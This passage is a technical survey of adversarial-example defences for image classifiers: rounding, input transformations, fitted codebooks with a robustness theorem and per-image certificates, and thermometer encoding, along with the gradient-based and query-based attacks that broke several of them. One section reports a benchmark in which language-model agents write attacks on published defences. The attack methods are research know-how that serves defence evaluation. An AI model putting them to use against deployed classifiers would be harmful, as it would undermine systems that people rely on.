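A success rate of 100% means less here than in an experiment with a fixed budget, because the attacker could make the perturbation as large as necessary. Rounding increased the average size on CIFAR-10 more than fourfold, to almost twice the usual L2 limit of 0.5. Part of that increase is probably due to a weak search. The combined detector also uses the rounded image, yet smaller perturbations got past it, so the attack on rounding alone had evidently missed smaller perturbations that would have worked. On MNIST, rounding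 to two levels removes any change that leaves a black pixel below 0.5, so perturbations that rely on changing black pixels exceed the usual L-infinity budget of 0.3.

He and colleagues also tried a method that searches over rounded images directly. It gives each pixel a probability for every level, draws an image from these probabilities and adjusts the probabilities by gradient steps. The method also succeeded on every MNIST digit but needed larger perturbations, averaging 7.49 in L2 size for two levels.

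The designers of the defence responded in a talk, *Feature Squeezing Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*. They accepted that an attacker who knows about squeezing can defeat it, but reported that such attacks rarely succeed when the size of the perturbation is limited. This is a fair objection to experiments that set no limit, but Chen and colleagues found that rounding gave little benefit on photographs even at fixed limits. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) also showed that simply using stronger settings of known attacks was enough to get past the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with little visible distortion.

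### Five image transformations on ImageNet

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested rounding on ImageNet together with four other ways of cleaning an image:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each value to eight levels (3 bits).
- JPEG compression saves the image at quality level 75 and opens it again.
- Cropping and rescaling averages the predictions for 30 random crops.
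- Total variance minimisation drops a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits the rest.
- Image quilting replaces small patches with similar ones from a million patches of clean images.

Guo and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation as its L2 length divided by that of the image. In one of their examples, an attack with an ε of 0.03 (nearly 8/255) has a size of 0.075 on this scale. Their attacker knew the network and its weights but not that the defender would transform the image. The best defences stopped 60% of these attacks. When they also trained the networks on transformed images, the networks correctly classified up to half of the attacked images after cropping, total variance minimisation or quilting. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak even against this attacker.

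They concluded that a strong transformation should be random and have no derivative, so that an attacker cannot compute gradients through it. Athalye and colleagues showed that neither property was enough. They attacked bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression using BPDA with the identity. For random transformations they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws r₁, …, rₘ:

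∇ₓ L ≈ (1/m) Σ ∇ₓ L(x, rⱼ).

Total variance minimisation and quilting are random and lack useful derivatives, so attacking them required both methods. The attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label for each image. It succeeded every time and reduced the strongest defence's accuracy from over 60% to 0%.

The budget was 0.01 on Guo and colleagues' scale, the smallest they had considered. Athalye and colleagues also state it as a root-mean-square change per pixel value, but give 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in their summary of results. If the typical pixel value is around 0.5, then 0.005 must be correct, since it is 1% of 0.5. This is little more than one 8-bit step.

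### Nine defences from one conference

These transformations were among nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They distinguish three causes:

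- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because a step such as rounding has no useful derivative. BPDA deals with these.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence is random. EOT averages out the variation.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit in very long computations. The attacker can avoid such a computation by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged, or replace it by a stand-in.

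One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which also failed under BPDA. The table gives the results for the other six:

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by distance to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (root-mean-square) | 0% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
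| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleaning by a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (cleaning by a generative model) | MNIST | 0.005 (root-mean-square) | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The designers of random resizing had measured 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. EOT samples only some of those choices at each step.

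The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy under L-infinity perturbations of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, and the other network kept 15% at 0.015.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence masks its gradients. Each is impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the attack works properly.

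- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can and then correct its course, so it has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. A white-box attacker knows more and could always run the black-box attack, so the gradients must be misleading.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100% success. Such an attacker could replace the image with one from another class.
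- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. If 100,000 or so random points in the ball include an error, an attack with useful gradients should have found one too.
- A larger budget does not increase success. Success cannot fall as the budget grows, and a much larger budget should raise it clearly.

Plain PGD on the one-pixel classifier shows four of the five signs of gradient masking. It fails at every budget, even an unlimited one, although random sampling and simple black-box attacks find the error. Comparing one-step and iterative attacks is uninformative here because both fail completely.

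### When a defence passes all five checks

Any of these signs is strong evidence that an attack is failing, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the attack is good. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights or intermediate results and learns during training how strong the noise should be. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten-step PGD. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks, averaging gradients over 25 random draws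 for the ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer.

| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The noise seemed to add almost ten percentage points to the ResNet-50's accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255. When the attack averaged gradients, the noisy network was more than six points less accurate than the same network without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested several ways of adding the noise, and under this attack all of them gave lower accuracy than using no noise.

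The counterexample's one gap is that Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report for the five checks and did not describe repeating them on their own ImageNet networks. The accuracy figures still show that the apparent gain from noise was not real. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checks, but do not claim that even this would catch every case.

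*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises the list for a different reason. The list's five checks mostly give yes-or-no answers, although networks can mask their gradients to different degrees, and they do not explain what has happened to the loss around an image. The paper proposes several graded measures that require little computation and no new attack for each defence.

### Attacks that use no gradients

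An attacker can also avoid the problem by not using gradients at all. The best-known example is the fourth attack in AutoAttack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Square Attack*. It needs only the model's scores for each label:

1. Add vertical stripes to the image, each one pixel wide, with every colour in a stripe randomly raised or lowered by ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position.
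3. For each colour, set the perturbation in the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
4. Keep the change if it reduces the lead of the correct label's score over the next best.
5. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

This approach works particularly well against rounding, because a pixel whose perturbation changes sign moves by 2ε, from one end of its range to the other, and crosses any rounding boundary in between. In the one-pixel example, the attack tries only the values 126 and 142, and 126 is an adversarial example.

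Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two training methods whose apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the network's scores for different images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. They ran PGD with 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
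|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Clean logit pairing | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

Gradient masking makes some black-box attacks as unreliable as PGD. SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient from the model's scores, left the first network at 62.1% accuracy. An attack that estimates slopes by making tiny changes to the input would also measure zero slope when the input is rounded.

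Gradient masking can occur unintentionally. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained against L-infinity attacks, seemed fairly robust to L2 perturbations of size 2.5, keeping 36.0% accuracy under PGD with 100 restarts. One run of Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed using knowledge of the particular defence it targets. In 2017 almost no papers on defences tested their defences against one, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were good enough. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the claimed figure, in most cases to that of an undefended model.

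They needed no new techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. BPDA is easy to misuse in this way because an approximation that works for rounding may be a poor one for another step.

Some evaluations also maximised a loss that did not properly measure the attack's success, so even a perfect search would have failed to find errors. Several defences were reported to gain extra benefit from adversarial training, but they were less robust than adversarial training alone because their designers had trained them on perturbations from a weak attack. A weak training attack may also explain why the noisy networks in Popovic and colleagues' experiment were less robust than the plain ones, though more accurate on clean images.

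Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could design attacks on defences. Each model worked as an agent that could write and run programs and revise them after seeing the results. It received the code for a defence and a description, usually the original paper, and had to produce adversarial images. Success is easy to check by running the defended classifier on the images.

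The benchmark includes 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the published implementations. The agent that did best on the published implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Research code is often messy and poorly documented, which may explain much of the difference. Carlini and colleagues dropped most of the 211 papers they selected because they could not get the code to run within a few hours.

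Published attacks on some of the defences may have been in the models' training data. This probably did not help much, because giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate. The scores are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents can break, because language models have improved a lot since then. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken, because they simplified some implementations and may have chosen poor settings for others.

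## When rounding protects: pixel values in separate clusters

Rounding leaves the average harmful movement at ε only if pixel values are evenly spread. In MNIST, nearly all pixel values are close to 0 or 1, so rounding to two levels removes most of what an attacker can do. Chen and colleagues asked why the same method does so little for photographs, and whether better-chosen levels could help.

### Two levels on handwritten digits

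When pixels are rounded to two levels, an attacker with the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 can push a pixel across the boundary at 0.5 only if the pixel starts between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding removes every change to the other pixels.

In MNIST, few pixels start between the clusters. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) found in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* that 81% of the pixels in the test images are exactly 0. At ε = 0.15, only 2.9% of all pixels can cross a threshold at 0.5. Chen and colleagues count about 47 of 784 pixels (6%) that can change in the median digit, apparently at the full budget of 0.3.

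Each of these 47 pixels changes by 1 when it flips, so the attacker can change the rounded values by at most 47/784, or about 0.06, on average across the image. Without rounding, the average change can reach about 0.3, five times as much. So few pixels can flip that their larger changes no longer make up for the pixels that stay the same.

The thresholds must also be far from the clusters. With four evenly spaced thresholds, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a perturbation of ε = 0.15 can push 10.3% of the pixels across one. With six, the lowest threshold is at 1/7, or about 0.143, so the same perturbation can push every black pixel across it, and the share of all pixels that can cross a threshold rises to 100%.

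### Results against a white-box attacker

Chen and colleagues used BPDA with their smooth stand-in to attack the networks with rounding, and PGD to attack those without. Besides MNIST and the photographs, they tested on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST but with many more shades of grey. The networks below were not trained on rounded images.

| Dataset and training | Budget | Levels | Clean, no rounding | Clean, rounded | Attacked, no rounding | Attacked, rounded |
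|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 2 | 99.17% | 98.76% | 0.00% | 75.39% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 2 | 98.40% | 98.18% | 92.72% | 97.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.1 | 2 | 91.18% | 77.18% | 0.00% | 38.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.1 | 2 | 86.26% | 82.68% | 71.53% | 66.52% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 8/255 | 16 | 97.35% | 97.15% | 7.83% | 13.88% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 8/255 | 16 | 94.11% | 93.85% | 74.34% | 75.66% |
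| ImageNet, ordinary | 1/255 | 8 | 94.50% | 88.10% | 27.50% | 30.80% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 4/255 | 8 | 96.40% | 94.00% | 5.20% | 12.90% |

On MNIST, rounding helps both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network and barely reduces clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, it helps the ordinary network but makes the adversarially trained one worse, even though the perturbation budget is only a third as large. A threshold at 0.5 erases the difference between a light grey shirt and a white one, and losing this detail hurts the adversarially trained network more than removing the perturbations helps it.

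The two ImageNet rows are not comparable because the attack on the adversarially trained network had a larger budget and took more steps. The gain of 7.7 percentage points is the largest in the table for an adversarially trained network, but with rounding, the network still misclassifies 87% of the attacked images.

The CIFAR-10 results show the effect of changing the number of levels. The perturbation budget was 2/255 for the ordinary networks and 8/255 for the adversarially trained one. "Retrained" refers to the ordinary network after further training on rounded images.

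| Levels | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Retrained: clean | Retrained: attacked | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% | 80.38% | 46.44% | 74.59% | 34.30% |
| 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 92.27% | 28.13% | 86.51% | 46.80% |
| 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% | 94.22% | 13.84% | 87.09% | 47.11% |
| 32 | 94.40% | 4.51% | 94.81% | 6.10% | 87.20% | 47.20% |
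| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | – | – | 87.25% | 45.50% |

For the ordinary networks, using fewer levels increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and no row in the table is high in both. The highest robust accuracy, 46.44% with two levels and retraining, is about the same as the adversarially trained network's without rounding. But the attacks on that network had a perturbation budget four times as large, and its clean accuracy is about seven points higher.

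For the adversarially trained network, rounding to 16 levels adds 1.6 points. This gain is small enough that it may come from a slightly weaker attack rather than from real protection, since the attack used exact gradients on the unrounded network but approximate gradients on the rounded one.

This trade-off hardly arises on MNIST. Coutinho and colleagues studied weightless neural networks, which look up binary patterns in memory tables instead of multiplying inputs by weights. Going from one threshold per pixel to six changed clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point but made attacks far more successful. The researchers computed perturbations at ε = 0.15 on a substitute network, using an iterative attack with momentum. Of the images that fooled the substitute, 7.4% also fooled the classifier with one threshold, and 39.7% fooled the one with six.

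### Levels fitted to the data

Evenly spaced levels don't depend on where the pixel values lie. Chen and colleagues give an example with one-pixel images, in which one class has values near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1. If the allowed values are 0.6 and 1 instead, the rounding boundary moves to 0.8 and the classes remain distinct, even if an attacker can change the pixel by somewhat less than 0.2.

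Each allowed value is a codeword, and the whole set is a codebook. In a colour image, a codeword is a colour specified by three numbers, and the defence replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword. The codewords in a good codebook must be far enough apart that an attacker cannot easily change which one replaces a pixel, and the resulting images must keep enough information for accurate classification.

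One way to build a codebook is by density estimation:

1. Count how often each pixel value occurs in the training images.
2. Add the most frequent value to the codebook.
3. Remove all pixels within a distance r of that value.
4. Repeat until the codebook has k codewords.

Removing the neighbours in step 3 forces the codewords apart. The other method, k-medoids, starts with k randomly chosen pixels as codewords. It then swaps a codeword for another pixel whenever the swap reduces the total distance between all pixels and their nearest codewords. This makes the codebook representative of the pixels but does not guarantee that the codewords are far apart.

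On MNIST, both methods gave almost the same results as ordinary rounding, which is expected if the natural codewords are close to 0 and 1. On Fashion-MNIST, k-medoids did clearly better. With it, the adversarially trained network reached 73.63% accuracy under attack, compared with 66.52% with ordinary rounding and 71.53% with no rounding.

On photographs, the fitted codebooks helped little. Eight levels per colour channel allow 8³ = 512 colours, so a codebook of 500 colours is a fair comparison. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, density estimation with 500 codewords gave the ordinary network 91.21% clean accuracy and 9.01% under attack, while rounding to eight levels gave 83.66% and 9.12%. The fitted colours thus preserved more of the image but gave no more protection. After retraining, accuracy under attack was 19.81% with the fitted codebook and 28.13% with rounding. The adversarially trained network's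 accuracy stayed between 46% and 48% at 8/255 with either method and 300 or more codewords.

The colours in CIFAR-10 explain the failure. The training images contain about four million distinct colours, and a plot of them shows no separate clusters. The densest region lies along the line from black through grey to white, where one colour can have more than 1.5 million neighbours within 8/255. The density method puts its codewords on this line, so they are poor substitutes for strong colours far from it. There is also no gap between the pixels around one codeword and those around the next.

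Fitting an encoding to the data can also do harm if it puts boundaries, rather than codewords, where pixel values are common. BTHOWeN, a weightless network that Coutinho and colleagues tested, sets six thresholds per pixel from the mean and spread of that pixel's training values. If a pixel has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, four thresholds chosen this way would lie between 0.758 and 0.842, and a change from 0.75 to 0.85 would cross all of them. On MNIST, randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 at every pixel reduced BTHOWeN's accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. With evenly spaced thresholds, the same network had a clean accuracy of 94.16% and lost none of it under this noise.

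### A theorem for well-separated codewords

Chen and colleagues also proved that a fitted codebook works if the pixels really form clusters. They assume that each image arises in two steps. Every pixel first takes one of k true codewords, and then a small random disturbance shifts it. The assumptions are:

- Any two true codewords are at least Γ apart, measured by the L-infinity norm.
- Each codeword is equally common on average. This could be relaxed, as long as no codeword is too rare to find.
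- No disturbance exceeds Γ/8, and a disturbance of size t has probability αe^(−t²/σ²), where σ sets the typical size and α makes the probabilities add up to 1.
- Γ > 16ν, where ν measures how precisely the density method can find the true codewords.

The precision depends on the noise and the amount of data:

ν = σ √( log( 1 / (1/k − 2γ/α) ) ), with γ = √( (4/N) log(K/δ) ).

N is the number of training pixels, K is the number of possible values per colour channel, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. As N grows, γ approaches 0 and ν approaches σ√(log k), which is 0.83σ for two codewords (k = 2).

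Under these assumptions, the density method with r = 2ν finds codewords within ν of the true ones, with probability at least 1 − δ. An attacker with a budget of up to 5ν then cannot change the codeword of any pixel. Since ν is below Γ/16, three distances separate an attacked pixel from its own codeword:

- at most 2/16 of Γ from the natural disturbance,
- less than 5/16 of Γ from the attack,
- less than 1/16 of Γ from the error in the codebook.

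The errors together come to less than half of Γ. The pixel therefore stays at least half of Γ away from every other codeword, and always rounds back to its own.

This reduces the attacker's options, but the defence still needs a decent classifier. The network has to correctly classify an image in which each true codeword is replaced by its slightly different counterpart in the codebook. The theorem guarantees that robust accuracy is at least the network's accuracy under the worst such substitution that moves no codeword by more than ν.

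MNIST nearly meets the conditions. If black and white are the codewords, Γ is 1 and ν can be almost 1/16, so the theorem covers budgets up to about 0.31, just above the customary 0.3. But every pixel would have to lie within 0.125 of black or white, and the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes do not.

Photographs are far from meeting these conditions at 8/255. A budget of eight steps requires codewords more than 16 × 8/5 = 25.6 steps apart on the 8-bit scale. Pixel values could then differ from their codeword by only about three steps, and in each colour channel roughly three quarters of the range between neighbouring codewords would have to be empty. A gradual change of brightness across a wall or a sky would violate this requirement.

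*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares two artificial classification problems with d input values. In both, one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. In one problem, the values of each class follow a bell curve around that class's mean, and every learning method needs many more examples to become robust. The number grows roughly as ε²√d.

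In the other problem, each value is either −1 or +1 and agrees with a fixed pattern for its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to withstand attack. But a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of any value, so a threshold at 0 restores the original image exactly. A classifier behind that threshold is therefore as accurate under attack as on clean images, and again needs only one example. Schmidt and colleagues based this problem on MNIST. When they added a fixed threshold to an MNIST network, with no other change to the network or its training, its robustness came close to the best then known at ε = 0.1.

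### A certificate for individual images

Real images do not follow the theorem's assumptions exactly, but a program can check a given image directly. The check of Chen and colleagues begins by listing the codewords each pixel could reach. Let D be the distance from a pixel x to its nearest codeword. An attack can increase this distance to D + ε at most, and can bring x no closer to another codeword c than |x − c| − ε. The pixel can therefore switch to c only if

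|x − c| ≤ D + 2ε.

In an image of three pixels with values 0.1, 0.35 and 0.9, each pixel is rounded to 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the attacker has a budget of 0.3 per pixel before rounding. The pixel at 0.1 is 0.1 from black and 0.9 from white. The limit for reaching white is 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7, so the pixel stays black. By the same calculation, the pixel at 0.9 stays white. The pixel at 0.35 is 0.65 from white, within its limit of 0.95, so it can become black or white. The network can therefore receive only (0, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1). If it classifies both correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed.

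With many codewords, the list may include some that the pixel cannot reach because a third codeword lies in between. This makes the certificate conservative but never wrong. With two codewords on a greyscale, the list is exact.

The check is difficult because the number of combinations doubles with every pixel that can change. Chen and colleagues set a limit for each budget, from about a billion combinations (2³⁰) at ε = 0.1 down to 34 million (2²⁵) at ε = 0.3, and skipped any image that exceeded the limit. They ran the check on all 10,000 MNIST test images with codewords from the density method.

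| Budget ε | Certified correct | Error found | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.10% | 1.90% | 0.00% |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At ε = 0.1, robust accuracy on these images is between 96.43% and 97.73%, with the upper figure counting every skipped image as robust. The best certified figure that Chen and colleagues could cite for this budget was 94.18%, from a much more complicated method. Allowing for the chance that the test images were unusually easy, they can claim with 99% confidence that robust accuracy on MNIST digits in general is at least 94.97%.

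At ε = 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, the same reasoning shows only that robust accuracy is between 4.31% and 99.98%. The program found fewer errors than at smaller budgets because it skipped nearly all the images on which it might have found one. The high accuracy in the attack experiments at this budget is therefore unproven and rests only on the failure of the attacks tried.

With some classifiers, we can check that a prediction is safe without trying every combination of changes. In the simplest weightless network that Coutinho and colleagues studied, each memory table reads a group of threshold bits and gives each class one vote or none. If an attacker can alter the input of at most q tables, the correct class loses at most q votes and a rival gains at most q, so the prediction is safe whenever the correct class leads by more than 2q votes. With four alterable tables, a lead of nine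 is enough. A deep network has no such fixed limit on the effect of one changed pixel.

### Why photographs should resist the method

For photographs, Chen and colleagues offer an argument instead of a proof. Two images belong to the same equivalence class if rounding turns them into the same image. These classes divide up the attacker's ball, and the attacker needs to reach only one that the network misclassifies. The argument has three steps.

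1. *The ball contains many small regions with different labels.* This is a claim about ordinarily trained networks, which tiny perturbations can fool at almost any image.
2. *Accurate classification requires many equivalence classes.* If the codewords are few and far apart, images that need different labels become identical. If they are many and close together, the attacker can reach a large number of them. This step concerns the data and the codebook, and it applies however the network was trained.
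3. *Some region with a wrong label probably lies in an equivalence class other than that of the original image.* The attacker then has an adversarial example. This follows only if the ball contains such regions, so it too assumes an ordinarily trained network.

Clean accuracy and robustness conflict in a second one-pixel example, where the range from 0 to 1 consists of m narrow intervals whose labels alternate between two classes. With far fewer than m codewords, each codeword covers several intervals of both classes, so clean accuracy is poor. With about m codewords, the classes stay separate, but neighbouring codewords are only about 1/m apart, so a small perturbation changes the label.

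To compare datasets, Chen and colleagues multiplied together the number of codewords each pixel in an image can reach. For MNIST with two codewords, the median digit has about 47 pixels that can reach both, which gives 2⁴⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ equivalence classes. The paper gives the product as 47, but that is the number of these pixels. For CIFAR-10 with 300 codewords, the median product is about 300²⁷⁶, or 10⁶⁸⁴, which corresponds to four or five reachable codewords for each of the 1,024 pixels.

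The contrast is real, but the count is only a rough guide to difficulty. Like the earlier counts of distinct images, it doesn't measure how far a pixel moves when it changes codeword. Adversarially trained networks also resist many attacks on CIFAR-10 without any rounding, when the ball contains the most distinct images.

The third step also has a gap. A small region with a wrong label matters only if a rounded image falls inside it, because the network receives only rounded images. Retraining on rounded images can also move these regions, which may be why it raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with eight levels from 9.12% to 28.13%. The argument makes failure plausible for an ordinary network behind a rounding step, but for adversarially trained networks the evidence comes from the experiments, where rounding changed little.

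After adversarial training on discretised CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under attack was nearly 100% on the training images but below 50% on the test images. Chen and colleagues think this is because the training corrects the labels of the equivalence classes that attacks on training images can reach, while attacks on test images lead to other classes. But Schmidt and colleagues found the same gap without any discretisation. In their experiment, accuracy under attack was 100% on the training images and 47% on the test images, so rounding does not close the gap and probably does not cause it.

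### Later tests on two-level images

The strongest later test of rounding on MNIST used many more attacks. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary network on digits rounded at 0.5 and rounded the test images the same way. They attacked it with BPDA using the identity, slopes estimated from small changes to the input, perturbations made for other networks, and attacks that use only the predicted label. They counted the network as fooled on an image if any attack succeeded.

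| Network | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | Median L-infinity size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 0.08 |
| Ordinary with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 0.34 |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0.34 |

The 64% is well below the 75% to 81% that Chen and colleagues measured for ordinary networks with two levels. The networks differ, but the attacks probably account for part of the gap, since no single L-infinity attack reduced accuracy below 67%. Rounding still gives real protection here, as attacks that need no gradients confirm. For half of the digits, fooling the rounded network takes as large a change as fooling the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network looks much better at 0.3 partly because it was trained with that budget.

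Rounding did not help against L2 attacks, because a grey pixel has to move only as far as the threshold. Schott and colleagues used this to shrink their perturbations by setting every altered pixel either back to its original value or to exactly 0.5, which left the network's decision unchanged.

Even the L-infinity robustness partly reflects how it is tested. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a thresholded MNIST model that withstands changes of up to about 0.5 to each pixel. The model still fails on invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images altered so that people see a different digit. Rounding makes the altered image identical to the original, so the model confidently gives the old label.

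Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, turned the question round and changed the data instead of the defence. They made MNIST less black and white by blurring it, and made CIFAR-10 more extreme by pushing each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

At p = 2 the image is unchanged, and as p grows it approaches two-level rounding. For example, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at p = 8. A new network was trained and attacked on each version, at the usual perturbation budgets of 0.3 and 8/255.

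| Version of the dataset | Ordinary training: clean | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two levels | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most blurred | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, two levels | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

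Under ordinary training, clean accuracy hardly changes until the photographs become very crude, but robustness changes greatly. Provable robustness changes too. With one certification method, Ding and colleagues guaranteed a robust accuracy of 97.0% at ε = 0.3 on two-level MNIST, but only 62.3% on the original.

Ding and colleagues tested two simple explanations. The first is that clipping leaves the attacker less room to change values at 0 or 1. But letting values go outside that range hardly helped the attack, except for a loss of two points on two-level MNIST. The second is that more extreme images are further apart, but this cannot be the full explanation. When they narrowed the gap between the two pixel values in two-level MNIST until its classes were as close together as those of a blurred version, 98.6% of predictions stayed the same under attack, compared with 91.3% for the blurred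 version. The two values were still 0.82 apart, more than twice the attack's budget. This fits the cluster explanation, although Ding and colleagues reached no definite answer.

These figures do not show that a defender can make photographs safe by increasing their contrast, because Ding and colleagues let the attacker change the image only after its conversion. A real attacker usually supplies the photograph before the defence processes it, and the conversion can then enlarge a small change. At p = 8, lowering a pixel from 0.52 by 8/255 changes its converted value from 0.72 to 0.31.

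On two-level CIFAR-10, robust accuracy depends heavily on whether the attacker acts before or after the rounding. If the attacker acts after it, a second rounding removes every perturbation below 0.5, and robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy of about 80%. Chen and colleagues trained a network on the same two-level images, also with a clean accuracy of 80%, but let the attacker change the photographs before the rounding. The network's accuracy fell to 46.44% with a perturbation size of only 2/255.

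## Thermometer encoding: the idea, the claimed results and the attack that overturned them

A rounded pixel value is still a single number, which the first layer of the network multiplies by a weight just as it would the original value. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, kept the levels but replaced the number with a binary vector, so that the first layer could respond to each level separately. Their best CIFAR-10 network seemed to classify 79.16% of images correctly at a budget of 0.031, where the best earlier result was 50.00%. In the same year, a better attack reduced accuracy to 30% on a network of the same design.

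### Two codes for a pixel value

Divide the range from 0 to 1 into k equal levels. A one-hot code has k positions, with a 1 at the position of the pixel's level and 0s everywhere else. A thermometer code has a 1 for every threshold that the value has passed, much as the liquid in a thermometer fills the tube up to the current temperature. With thresholds at 1/k, 2/k and so on, position j of the code is

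τ(x)ⱼ = 1 if x > j/k, and 0 otherwise.

With ten levels, three sample values have these codes:

| Pixel value | One-hot code | Thermometer code, 1s first | Thermometer code, 1s last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0100000000 | 1000000000 | 0111111111 |
| 0.66 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 | 0000001111 |
| 0.92 | 0000000001 | 1111111110 | 0000000001 |

Athalye and colleagues put the 1s first in the encoding, while Buckman and colleagues put them last, which swaps every 0 and 1. Both forms hold the same information, and a network can convert between them by reversing the signs of its first-layer weights and adjusting a constant. The examples below put the 1s first, so a brighter pixel has more of them. The tenth position is then always 0, because no pixel value exceeds 1.

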